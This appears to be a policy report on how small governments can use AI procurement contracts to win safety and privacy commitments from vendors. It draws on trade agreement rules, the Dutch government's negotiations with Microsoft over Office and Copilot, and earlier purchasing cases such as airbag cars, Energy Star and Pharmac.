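Actual contracts so far give the optimists little support. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that they overwhelmingly lacked provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability. California is a far larger customer than New Zealand, so size alone does not explain this. Conditions cannot spread to other customers unless someone first puts them in a contract. The findings do not make clear how often vendors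 refused such terms or how often officials never asked for them.

### What the WTO agreement lets a buyer specify

New Zealand, Singapore and Canada have joined the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, and Canada's commitments extend to provincial bodies. The agreement opens many government contracts to suppliers from other member countries. *Overeenkomst inzake overheidsopdrachten*, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, contains the revised English text.

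The agreement applies only to purchases by listed bodies above certain values. *Annex 16A* (2022) of New Zealand's trade agreement with Britain sets New Zealand's threshold for goods and services bought by central government at 130,000 Special Drawing Rights, a unit of account based on five major currencies. That is a little under US$200,000. The *Government Procurement (Application) Order 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) requires Singapore's central ministries to open many purchases worth S$161,870 or more to American suppliers.

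A subscription with a small monthly bill can still reach these thresholds. Under the WTO agreement, a buyer values a contract with no end date at 48 times the monthly payment, and it may not split a purchase to avoid the rules. At US$30 a person each month, an open-ended subscription for about 130 people would be valued at US$187,200. Smaller purchases may fall outside the agreement, but they also give the buyer less to bargain with.

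For a purchase that the agreement covers, a buyer can write safety requirements into the technical specification. The definition of a specification includes a product's "quality, performance, safety and dimensions", as well as the processes and methods for producing it. A government could therefore require that a model refuse certain dangerous requests. It could also require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities before supplying it, since the test would be part of how the developer made the product.

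Specifications have to concern what the government is buying, so some promises about conduct are harder to include. A requirement to secure the model supplied under the contract fits the definition of a specification well, but one to secure every unreleased model in the developer's laboratory does not, and the buyer would probably have to seek it as a separate contract term.

Tractatenblad's text also bars specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Where appropriate, buyers must describe the performance they want instead of a particular design, and rely on international standards where these exist. They may name a brand only when there is no other clear way to describe what they need, and must then add words such as "or equivalent". A tender should therefore require a certain score on a published safety test instead of a certain company's safety method. International standards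 help a small buyer because a vendor will struggle to portray a widely accepted test as a local trade barrier. But if Sanchez-Graells is right, the standards may be weak.

Buyers may also score safety when comparing bids. The agreement lists price, quality and technical merit as possible evaluation criteria but allows others. Buyers must disclose every criterion and its relative importance in the tender.

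A buyer has less freedom to set conditions on who may bid. It may impose only those essential to ensure that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity to do the work. A requirement that the company have good security could qualify if the contract involves sensitive data, but a general requirement that bidders be responsible AI companies probably would not.

However, a government with supporting evidence may exclude a company for false declarations, professional misconduct or serious failures under an earlier contract. This would strengthen the yearly certificate in the illustrative incident clause, because a company that submits a false one could lose future contracts as well as the current one.

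The agreement also restricts what a buyer can bargain for. Governments may not seek or take account of an "offset", a condition that encourages local development, such as local investment or technology licensing. Ontario's points for a vendor's presence in the province look like the kind of preference this rule targets, although they would be lawful if the purchase fell outside the agreement or within one of Canada's exceptions. The ban may make safety commitments more attractive to negotiators, since they cannot use their bargaining power to obtain a local office.

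The WTO agreement does not cover non-contractual agreements, so a government can sign an MOU that welcomes both a developer's investment and its help with safety research. The government would risk breaching the WTO agreement if it then favoured that developer in a tender because of the investment.

A buyer may negotiate with bidders if it announced negotiations in the tender notice, or if no bid is clearly the best. If it changes its requirements partway through, it must tell all participating suppliers it knows of and give them time to adjust. An official who persuades one developer to accept an unexpected safety clause, and wants to make it a requirement, must therefore give the other bidders time to respond before awarding the contract.

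A government may depart from the rules when a purchase is indispensable to national security. It may also take measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety", as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade restriction. The Singapore Statutes Online text lets contracting authorities exclude a purchase on similar grounds.

A condition meant to stop criminals stealing a dangerous model could plausibly count as a public safety measure. But the exception requires the measure to be "necessary", a demanding test in trade law, and a challenger could argue that a less restrictive condition would have worked. A buyer would be safer writing an ordinary, non-discriminatory specification and relying on the exception only if that specification is challenged.

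### Why a purchase may require what a law may not

The three countries also belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). Its members kept most of the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States withdrew. The CPTPP incorporates the earlier text by reference, including its procurement chapter (Government of Canada, *PN 136*).

Article 14.17, which the non-profit group KEI reproduces, bars a member from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member country as a condition of selling or using that software in its territory. The ban covers mass-market software but not software used for critical infrastructure. A hosted chatbot that millions of people use might well count as mass-market software, but a model's weights may not count as source code.

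The source-code ban does not apply to government procurement. Article 14.2(3), in Thư Viện Pháp Luật's *Hiệp định TPP* (2015), excludes procurement from the whole chapter on electronic commerce, along with information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. Article 14.17 also allows source-code terms in "commercially negotiated contracts", according to Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. A government that asks for source code when buying software therefore has two grounds for saying it has not broken the ban.

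Suppose New Zealand passed a law barring everyone in the country from using a Canadian company's mass-market AI product until the company showed its code to a regulator. That would probably violate Article 14.17. The article would not apply if a New Zealand ministry instead made inspection of the code a condition of its own purchase. The company could refuse the ministry and still sell to everyone else in New Zealand, whereas refusing to comply with the law would shut it out of the whole market, so it is reasonable to treat the two demands differently.

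The CPTPP's ban on demanding source code protects only software owned by people or companies from member countries, and the United States is not a member. A New Zealand law that demanded code owned by an American company would therefore not breach this article, although the United States might object for other reasons. Canada, however, has an agreement with the United States and Mexico, in effect since 2020, that contains its own ban. That agreement's digital trade chapter also excludes government procurement, so a Canadian province can ask an American vendor for access as a customer even where a general law might be open to challenge.

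For most governments, the exemption is more useful for keeping data in the country. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?* explains that the agreement also stops members from requiring companies to store data on local servers. A law requiring this of every AI company could break the rule unless an exception applied. Singapore and Ontario can still put data residency conditions in their own contracts, because the electronic commerce chapter does not cover those purchases. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which New Zealand and Singapore founded with Chile, also leaves out most government procurement, as MTI's *Text of the DEPA* shows.

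Despite these exclusions, the CPTPP's separate procurement chapter applies to covered purchases, and its definition of a technical specification includes safety and the methods of providing a service, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. A government also can't avoid the ban on source-code demands by calling a rule for private companies procurement.

A right to ask for source code is also of little use if the developer will not agree. Leaked training code could cost a frontier company far more than the US$11.6 million margin in the New Zealand illustration, so it would almost certainly refuse. Letting the buyer watch an independent expert run safety tests on the developer's premises would cost the company less and carry less risk. A Canadian province could model a clause allowing this on the federal government's right to test proprietary software.

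## How the Dutch government changed Microsoft's terms

In the bargaining model, a small buyer can win data commitments and narrow duties to share information, but little else. The closest real test is the Dutch government's negotiations with Microsoft over office software in 2018 and 2019 and, starting in 2024, over an AI assistant.

SLM Rijk, a vendor-management unit in the Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiated with Microsoft for the Dutch government. In 2019 it covered about 300,000 workstations in the ministries, the tax administration, the police, the judiciary and independent public bodies. At the US$30 a month assumed in the New Zealand example, an AI subscription for every workstation would cost US$108 million a year, or about 0.04% of Microsoft's 2023/24 revenue. The Dutch government is therefore a bigger customer than New Zealand's, but still a small one for Microsoft.

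### What Office was sending to Microsoft

In 2018 SLM Rijk hired the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of the risks a product poses to the people whose data it handles. The consultants examined what the software transmitted instead of relying on Microsoft's documentation.

Office ProPlus, the version of Microsoft Office installed on officials' computers, sent Microsoft diagnostic data about how each person used the software. Administrators could not inspect or stop these transmissions. Microsoft reserved the right to change what it collected and to use the data for its own purposes, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting* (2019).

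This broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, according to a letter to parliament from the same ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2019). The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Microsoft was selling the government a service but deciding for itself how to use some of the data, as a controller would.

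On 26 October 2018 Microsoft agreed to change its products so that government bodies could use them lawfully. It delivered a new version of Office at the end of April 2019, and the government had it tested before accepting it.

### The terms of May 2019

The two sides agreed new contract terms in early May. Microsoft could use the data for only three purposes: to provide and improve the service, keep it up to date and keep it secure. It had previously allowed itself eight, including any purpose it considered compatible with the others, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019). The new terms also banned profiling, data analytics, market research and advertising unless the government asked for them. Microsoft could not use the diagnostic data to recommend products that the customer hadn't bought.

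The government also won the right to audit Microsoft's compliance. It committed to hiring an independent auditor every year and publishing a summary of the findings. That August, Paul van den Berg, the government's vendor manager for Microsoft, said it "remains to be seen" how auditing would work in practice.

Microsoft changed the software as well. Users could now view the diagnostic data from their own devices, and administrators could reduce what Office collected. Privacy Company found little difference between the two lowest settings, although Microsoft had said that the lower one would send no diagnostic data about the installed software. Microsoft replied that it always collected certain other data, for example to check licences. Privacy Company still concluded that Office ProPlus posed no known high risks if administrators followed its advice.

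The new terms did not cover the mobile Office apps or Windows 10 Enterprise, and Office Online lacked some of the technical improvements. At least three of the iPhone and iPad apps sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk therefore advised government bodies to avoid Office Online and the mobile apps for now, and to set Windows to its lowest level of data collection. In their letter four weeks before Privacy Company published these findings, the ministers had been more reassuring, and raised no privacy objection to Windows 10 Enterprise as long as agencies followed the guidelines.

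### How the terms reached other customers

Microsoft made the product changes available to enterprise customers worldwide in 2019, but the contract terms initially applied only to bodies covered by SLM Rijk's contract. Other European institutions showed cloud providers the Dutch findings and asked for changes, but some found the providers unwilling to make them. On 29 August 2019, more than 100 representatives of public institutions met in The Hague to plan joint negotiations.

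On 18 November, Microsoft announced in *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* that it would offer all its commercial customers terms based on the Dutch ones. It expected to have them ready for public bodies and large companies in early 2020.

Microsoft was under pressure from the European Data Protection Supervisor as well as the Dutch government. The Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, had been investigating their Microsoft contracts since April and reported "serious concerns" in October (Fontana, *EDPS welcomes update of Microsoft’s privacy policy*). Microsoft (2019) had credited the Dutch ministry in July with pushing it "to do more", but it also described the changes as part of complying with the GDPR. The public record doesn't show which pressure mattered more.

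Other customers did not get everything the Dutch had won. The yearly audit was part of the Dutch state's own contract, and Microsoft did not offer it to anyone else in its announcement. Microsoft said it had adapted some "customer-specific changes" for its other customers, but did not list them. It said it would also act as a controller for tasks such as account management, financial reporting and fighting cyberattacks, whereas Privacy Company had described it as only a processor for its online services under the Dutch deal.

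New Office 365 customers would receive the improved terms automatically, but existing customers had to negotiate an amendment, according to Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* (2019). SLM Rijk kept its own terms until it could compare the two versions. So did the association of Dutch municipalities and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research.

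### Copilot and the advice not to use it

The second negotiation concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's own cloud. Copilot can search an organisation's internal files, so it may reveal documents that the organisation has not properly restricted, according to IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for Dutch municipalities.

SLM Rijk and SURF published their assessments of Copilot in December 2024. Both found four high risks, caused mainly by Microsoft's lack of openness about how it handled personal data. SLM Rijk advised government IT chiefs in a memo, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), that agencies could not yet use Copilot lawfully. It had suggested fixes, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SLM Rijk allowed existing trials to continue if they were small and well supervised.

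SURF advised schools and universities not to use Copilot for now, according to the VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). Computable reported that SURF would withdraw this advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks.

Microsoft responded with a letter from Aleš Holeček, one of its chief technology officers, which Belghmidi published in full in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. In the letter, Microsoft set a deadline of 4 April 2025 for action on four concerns and said it expected SLM Rijk to amend the assessment to show that Microsoft had addressed them. By spring, according to de Ranitz in *Microsoft Update*, Microsoft believed it had addressed the concerns ahead of time and in a way that would benefit all its commercial customers.

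The assessors only partly agreed. The *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), which Privacy Company prepared for SURF, rated two risks as medium and nine as low. The table compares Microsoft's commitments with the situation in September 2025.

| Concern | What Microsoft committed to | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping diagnostic data | A limit of 18 months, with security and legal exceptions | Medium risk: assessors considered 18 months excessive |
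| People's access to their own data | Work on a better format for its replies, and a reading guide | Low risk: Microsoft had explained why some fields were empty |
| Openness about data use | More detail on types of data, purposes and retention | Low risk: Microsoft had expanded its documentation |
| Accuracy of personal data in answers | Discuss an industry standard; investigate ways for customers to check accuracy | Medium risk: planned changes to the interface not yet in place |

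The low ratings applied only if institutions took the recommended precautions themselves. They had to write clear policies, monitor the quality of work done with Copilot and block its access to Microsoft's Bing search engine. SURF also asked them to pass on any complaints about inaccurate personal data.

PPC Land reported one example of the accuracy problem: when asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. Microsoft had promised to add "friction" to the interface to encourage people to check answers, but the details were confidential and users did not have it yet.

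Microsoft had also added a "workplace harms" filter, meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages, but such a filter can also leave answers incomplete. Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and the assessors wanted more information and a way for customers to adjust it or turn it off.

### The reassessment of May 2026

SLM Rijk and SURF reassessed Copilot in 2026. The fullest account is Microsoft's, in the 27 May update to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026). Kimmijser reports that the two bodies left their advice unchanged and that the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft maintained that its 18-month limit complied with the GDPR and that customers were responsible for making sure users understood they were using generative AI.

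SURF put more weight on the remaining problems than Microsoft, whose headline was that deployment "remains possible", though the two accounts are compatible. Kuipers (2026), in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, reported on 10 September that SURF still saw some privacy risks despite Microsoft's improvements. The article links to a SURF notice that calls the risks "orange", meaning medium.

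The University of Twente, the subject of Kuipers's article, went ahead with a trial for 250 staff. Its security chief said that demand was high and that it was better to provide AI safely than to hold it back. The university had its own model, but not enough computing power to offer it to everyone.

### Which kinds of commitment the Dutch won

Most of the gains were data commitments, including the limits on what Microsoft could use data for, the ban on profiling and the 18-month limit. The audit right let the government check some of them. Product commitments included better privacy settings, fuller documentation and the promised changes to Copilot's interface. Neither negotiation produced a published supply commitment.

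None of the published terms required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights or delay a release. On accuracy, Microsoft offered "insights" into its responsible AI practices and talks on an industry standard, which was the closest it came to a commitment about its conduct as a developer. It also pointed to its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Australia's model clauses include as an option.

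The promises also came from Microsoft rather than OpenAI. Anthropic, too, has processed data for Microsoft 365 since January 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor*. Microsoft can therefore add a developer that has not negotiated with the Dutch government.

### Why Microsoft agreed

SLM Rijk negotiated for the whole central government, but each agency still decided which products to use, as in New Zealand. SLM Rijk's advantage was that it could tell every agency, with evidence, that using a product would break the law.

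The technical tests supplied that evidence, so SLM Rijk could show Microsoft what its own software was transmitting. A questionnaire might have produced the kind of vague answers that American agencies got on their AI fact sheets. Herald Jongen, one of the negotiators, also credited attention to detail and the government's control of the drafting.

Publishing the findings put more than the Dutch government's account at risk for Microsoft. The European supervisor cited the Dutch assessments when it announced its own investigation. Many organisations were also considering moving to Office 365 as support for older versions neared its end, so the findings could have cost Microsoft other sales.

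Advising against Copilot was also a more credible threat than leaving Microsoft altogether, but it is a weaker threat when the AI comes with software the customer already has. According to *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend* (van Gameren, 2026), a Rotterdam college first made Copilot available because it was part of its Microsoft 365 package.

SLM Rijk and SURF have since used the same method successfully with other vendors. Google accepted the role of processor and stronger audit rights after an assessment of its office software initially found ten high risks. SLM Rijk cleared Google's cloud service in July 2026, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* (2026). AFAS, a smaller software company, adapted its personnel software after SURF found 14 high risks, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek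 SURF*. All these negotiations, including those with Microsoft, were about privacy under the same law.

### How much the law did

The GDPR helped the negotiators partly by limiting what they could concede. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then the acting European Data Protection Supervisor, told the meeting in The Hague that institutions must use only processors that meet the law's requirements. So Dutch officials could truthfully tell Microsoft that they were not free to accept its old terms, which is the advantage Schelling described.

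The GDPR also made refusal more expensive, because regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. For Microsoft in 2023/24, the maximum fine would have been nearly US$10 billion, about 90 times the illustrative price of AI subscriptions for every Dutch government workstation. A fine of that size was never likely, but even a small chance of one could outweigh the value of the Dutch account.

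Other public buyers in Europe had similar legal protection in 2019 but could not get better terms on their own. The law gave them a good argument, but they lacked SLM Rijk's staff, test results and combined purchasing. Wiewiórowski said that smaller institutions could not do the same work as the Dutch on that scale.

The Copilot negotiations suggest that progress is much harder without a legal duty. Besides its privacy assessment, SLM Rijk began assessing Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act did not require this wider assessment for Copilot, and SLM Rijk suspended it after finding the method poorly suited to general-purpose AI. Microsoft made dated commitments in response to the privacy assessment, but SLM Rijk published no demands based on the wider one. The unsuitable method may explain this difference better than the lack of a legal duty, but at that stage the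 AI Act had given the negotiators less legal basis for demands than the older privacy law.

A clear breach probably also gave the government more leverage than the GDPR's general principles did. In 2019 Microsoft rewrote terms that the government had found unlawful. With Copilot, it disputed that keeping data for 18 months was too long, and it mostly offered talks in response to concerns about accuracy.

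### Keeping up with a changing product

The Dutch government has had to keep checking Microsoft's products since signing the new terms. The ministry's top official, Siebe Riedstra, said in 2019 that keeping up with changes in vendors' products and conditions cost "millions of euros a year".

One such change came in 2026, when Microsoft introduced "flex routing", which lets it process some Copilot requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when its European data centres are short of capacity. The feature is on by default for customer accounts created after 25 March, according to TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature*. Customers can turn it off. A year earlier, Microsoft had told its Dutch customers that a separate service guaranteed processing and storage in Europe.

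Privacy clearance also does not settle whether a government should depend on an American company. The tax administration stopped rolling out Microsoft 365 in the public cloud in July 2026 after severe criticism of its approach (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst stopt uitrol Microsoft 365 in de publieke cloud*). In September, MPs complained that the government could not say how much it spent with each IT vendor (Reijner, 2026, *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken*). Without those figures, officials will struggle to judge what their business is worth to a vendor.

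The government is trying to build its own AI chat tool, Vlam, as an alternative. In June 2026 it expected a broad launch later that year, according to Monterie's *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (2026). But that month the benefits agency UWV dropped Mistral's Le Chat, a European assistant, and continued its trial of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Monterie's *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral* (2026). After MPs raised concerns about dependence on American companies, the minister called the trial temporary and strictly limited, according to Dutch IT Channel's *UWV test Microsoft AI*.

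### What a buyer without the GDPR can copy

Microsoft gave enterprise customers everywhere the 2019 privacy settings and offered them the revised contract terms, so governments outside Europe have already received some of the benefit without having to negotiate for it. New Zealand cannot count on this happening again, but it can look for cases where changing a product for everyone would be cheaper for the vendor than maintaining a separate version for one government.

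A small agency can also use the published Dutch assessments to decide what to test and which questions to ask. Denmark's government produced its own 245-page assessment of Copilot, Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026). Microsoft also offers templates for such assessments, which Sahota announced in *“Build Your Own” M365 Copilot DPIA templates* (2025). The templates would save time, but they are a poor substitute for independent tests, because Microsoft's documentation did not cover everything that Office was transmitting.

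New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, which already negotiates with Microsoft, could publish test results and advise agencies not to use a product until the vendor fixes it. Size is not necessarily the main obstacle, because New Zealand's core public service, Singapore's public sector and Ontario's public service together employ about 270,000 people, slightly fewer than the number of Dutch workstations.

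The legal threat is harder to copy. Quebec comes closest, because its privacy law already dictates some contract terms. New Zealand's ministers could constrain their own negotiators in a similar way by amending the Government Procurement Rules to bar agencies from buying an AI product with an unresolved high risk. But the rule would not expose the vendor to a fine, so a vendor willing to lose the sale could still refuse to change its terms.

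The Dutch method also works best for problems that a customer can observe. Privacy Company could intercept the traffic leaving a computer and compare it with Microsoft's documentation. A government could test how a model responds to dangerous requests and publish the results, which might help it win product commitments. But it would need access to the developer's records, or an auditor with that access, to check how the developer secured the model or handled incidents.

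## Earlier purchases that changed a technology, and some that did not

The Dutch government, backed by a privacy law, got Microsoft to change its terms. Other governments have used purchases to change cars, refrigerators, computers, file formats and drug prices, sometimes with small orders. These older cases help show when one customer's condition changes the product for everyone else, although other pressures were usually pushing the same way.

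### Five thousand cars with airbags

By the early 1980s American carmakers had stopped selling airbags. General Motors had made only 10,321 cars with them, for the 1974 to 1976 model years, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*. In 1982 Gerald Carmen, who ran the federal government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), began pressing manufacturers for safer cars, and he later sought 5,000 sedans with driver-side airbags. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote at the time that General Motors opposed the specification and Ford was willing to meet it (Nader, in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*). In a later column, Nader reported that only Ford bid and that he himself had persuaded Carmen to try the idea.

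The order was small for Ford. The company was making about two million passenger cars a year by 1990, based on figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten*, so 5,000 cars would have been about 0.25% of its output. But the federal road safety agency also paid for the change, covering an estimated $1,050 a car according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), or about $5.25 million in all. Ford did not have to recover that money from customers who might not want airbags.

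When the cars arrived in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped manufacturers would offer airbags to anyone who wanted one and that private fleets would buy them too (Dole (1985), in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). Ford then sold a driver's airbag as an $815 option on the 1986 Tempo, the model it had supplied to the government, and on the similar Mercury Topaz. Four insurance companies bought Tempos for their own staff.

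The fleet also produced evidence, although the GAO had warned that it had too few cars to prove statistically that airbags prevented injuries. The GAO did expect to learn whether airbags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them. By March 1989 the airbags had inflated in 126 Tempo crashes with no recorded severe injuries (Roberts 1989, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*). One airbag had gone off in a parked, empty Tempo, which led to a design change.

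Airbags then spread quickly. Chrysler made them standard on six car lines in 1988, according to Automotive Fleet (1988), and Ford planned to fit them to about half its 1990 cars. But by then a federal order that Dole had signed in July 1984 required manufacturers to fit either driver's airbags or automatic seat belts (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). The order took effect in stages from the 1987 model year and covered all new cars by 1990. Customers found automatic belts awkward, so airbags became the more attractive way to comply. Mercedes had also reintroduced airbags for 1984, and a New York law made insurers give discounts on cars that had them.

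Nader credits the government's order with starting the competition that changed Chrysler's mind about airbags. Invention & Technology's history of the airbag does not mention the order. The order probably contributed, but less than Nader suggests. Carmen drew up his specification before Dole signed the rule, and Ford first offered the airbag option on a car it had already engineered for the government, so the purchase probably gave Ford a head start before the rule gave its competitors a reason to follow.

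The same agency had done much worse in 1968, when it sought 3,177 sedans for about $4.5 million and received one bid, from American Motors. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, blamed the extra features that the government demanded. The government also had a $1,500 price limit for a sedan. The 1968 and 1984 orders were similar in size and each drew one bidder, but in 1984 the agency paid separately for the feature it wanted and used the order to bring something new to the market.

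### Refrigerators and computers that use less power

Around 1990 Sweden's government tried a method called technology procurement, in which a group of buyers describes a product that nobody sells yet and promises an order to whoever makes it. Hans Westling's *Co-operative Procurement*, a book on the method, recommends specifying how a product should perform and leaving the design to the manufacturer.

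NUTEK, the Swedish industrial development agency, ran a purchasing competition for refrigerators. Electrolux won with a prototype that was 33% more efficient than the best model on the market and 44% more efficient than the most popular one, according to EcoMotion. The buyers' first order was for only about 600 units.

Customers later bought 3,350 of the refrigerators, which EcoMotion treats as proof of the order's impact. The sales show that other people wanted the product, but not that Electrolux's competitors improved theirs or that Electrolux would not have launched something similar a year or two later. Some of the sales may also have come from a labelling campaign that NUTEK ran to help shoppers find efficient appliances.

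The American government used a far larger budget to promote energy-saving computers. In 1992 its Environmental Protection Agency launched Energy Star, a voluntary label, initially for computers and monitors that switched to a low-power mode when idle. President Clinton ordered agencies to buy qualifying computers through *Executive Order 12845* (Federal Register, 1993), which describes the federal government as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. The order covered microcomputers, monitors and printers bought after 18 October 1993, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*.

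By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified, and all the major manufacturers were taking part. The change was cheap because laptops already had power-saving modes to extend battery life. Manufacturers had little reason to build a separate, less efficient desktop computer for private customers, so those customers got the feature without asking for it.

The label came before the order, and manufacturers could use it to advertise to any buyer, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The order probably sped up adoption, because a company that ignored the label would have lost its federal sales.

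Nearly every manufacturer could meet the specification in 1994, but it had become an obstacle within three years, even though the computer industry was changing more slowly than AI is now. Nextgov's *Pentium IIs noncompliant with EPA regs* (1997) reported that agencies were struggling to buy computers with both the newest, fastest chips and the required power-saving features. The Environmental Protection Agency has since revised the standard several times.

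### Massachusetts asks for a different file format

In September 2005 Massachusetts adopted a rule barring executive agencies from saving documents in Microsoft's formats after 1 January 2007, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin, which called it the first such step by any government. The state wanted to be sure that officials could still open its records decades later, whatever software they were using. Agencies would have to use PDF or OpenDocument, a published format that any company could build into its software.

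The rule affected about 80,000 users, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, which makes Massachusetts a slightly larger software customer than New Zealand's core public service. The condition was precise, and Microsoft could have afforded to meet it. But letting users save files in a rival format would have made it easier for customers to leave Office. Because other governments were considering similar rules, Microsoft stood to lose much more from setting a precedent than from paying for the programming.

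Microsoft did not add OpenDocument to Office in time. Two months after the rule, it said it would submit its own new format, Open XML, to a standards body, which approved it in December 2006. In 2007 Massachusetts accepted Open XML alongside OpenDocument, so its officials could keep using Microsoft's software. Microsoft added built-in OpenDocument support to Office in 2009, after several other governments had taken up the issue.

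Scholars have treated Massachusetts's open standards policy, which began in 2003, as a failure. *Lessons for Open Standard Policies* (Shah, Kesan and Kennis, 2007) is a case study of the policy. A later article, *Running code as part of an open standards policy*, argues that it failed because too few finished programs used OpenDocument and worked properly with one another when the state threatened to switch.

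Calling the Massachusetts effort a failure is slightly too harsh, because the state got Microsoft to publish its format through a standards body, and customers everywhere eventually got OpenDocument support, though Massachusetts can claim only part of the credit. But the state did not get what it asked for at the time, because Microsoft responded to the demand for an outside standard by having its own format recognised as one. If a government required bidders to follow a recognised safety standard, a frontier AI developer could similarly help write a standard that describes what it already does.

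### What Pharmac wins and what New Zealanders wait for

New Zealand already has an agency, Pharmac, that is good at bargaining with much larger foreign companies. Pharmac works within a limited budget and decides which medicines the public health system pays for, so a company that wants public funding for its drug there has to deal with Pharmac.

Pharmac uses this position to make suppliers compete. Companies negotiate with it over a medicine's price and the conditions on which patients can get the medicine, as the BMJ article *How New Zealand has contained expenditure on drugs* explains. When several companies make equivalent drugs, Pharmac can offer one of them the whole funded market in return for a low price. Pharmac said it had saved the health boards nearly NZ$6 billion between 2005 and 2016. *Pharmac savings background note*, by the economics consultancy NZIER, agrees that Pharmac's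 strategies have been highly successful in lowering prices, but points out that the claimed savings count only those lower prices and leave out what patients lose when Pharmac declines or delays a medicine.

That loss can be considerable. New types of diabetes medicine became available internationally in 2005, but New Zealand did not get the first of them until 2018, though it then paid less than comparable countries. *Pharmac wants to trim its controversial medicines waiting list* (Lorgelly, Te Ao and Edlin, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Pharmac listed 123 medicines it would like to fund if it had the money. PhRMA's *OECD 20 Country Report* (2026) counts 24 new medicines publicly funded in New Zealand over ten years, against an average of 157 in comparable countries. PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, wants Pharmac to buy more, and its count doesn't show how many of the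 missing medicines were worth their price.

The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Pharmac Review Summary of Submissions Final Report* (2022) records industry and consumer groups as saying that international companies were choosing not to supply the country because the process was long and funding unlikely. Some also defend waiting. The ministry's *Pharmac Review Final Report* (2022) describes weaker evidence for new cancer medicines, and prices that have risen without a matching rise in effectiveness.

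Pharmac shows that a country of five million can credibly threaten to refuse to buy, provided that someone has the authority to say no and the public will put up with the result. New Zealand's central software negotiators have no comparable authority because each agency chooses its own products.

But Pharmac has succeeded mostly in lowering prices. Medicines regulators, including New Zealand's own Medsafe, decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell, so Pharmac does not have to persuade drug companies to run safer trials. A government buying a frontier model would be trying to settle both safety and price in the same negotiation.

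Generic drugs also strengthen Pharmac's bargaining position, and open or older AI models could do the same for a software buyer. A ministry that can do its work adequately with last year's model can refuse a newer one. Waiting is riskier with AI models, though, because a model may be retired by the time a government secures it after two years of bargaining, while a good medicine may stay useful for decades.

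### When private builders copied California's cities

Economists have compared places that adopted a purchasing rule with similar places that did not, because case histories can't show what would have happened without the purchase. The most careful such study here, *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), examined California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. The standard was usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for features such as water efficiency. The rules did not apply to private buildings.

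Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener, so comparing them directly with other cities would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of environmental enthusiasm. They compared 26 cities that had adopted a rule by 2008 with 180 that had not, weighting the 180 so that each group made up the same share of both sets. The two sets then also looked alike on characteristics the researchers had not matched, such as income and education.

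Each year under a rule was associated with about 2.1 additional private buildings registered for LEED, which Simcoe and Toffel describe as an increase of about 30%. Cities bordering a city with a rule had about 12% more private registrations than their own matched controls. This second result helps answer the objection that the increase might have come from cities quietly favouring green buildings when granting planning permission.

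The evidence is weaker when the researchers follow the same cities over time. Registrations still rose faster in cities with a rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the neighbouring cities, a larger group.

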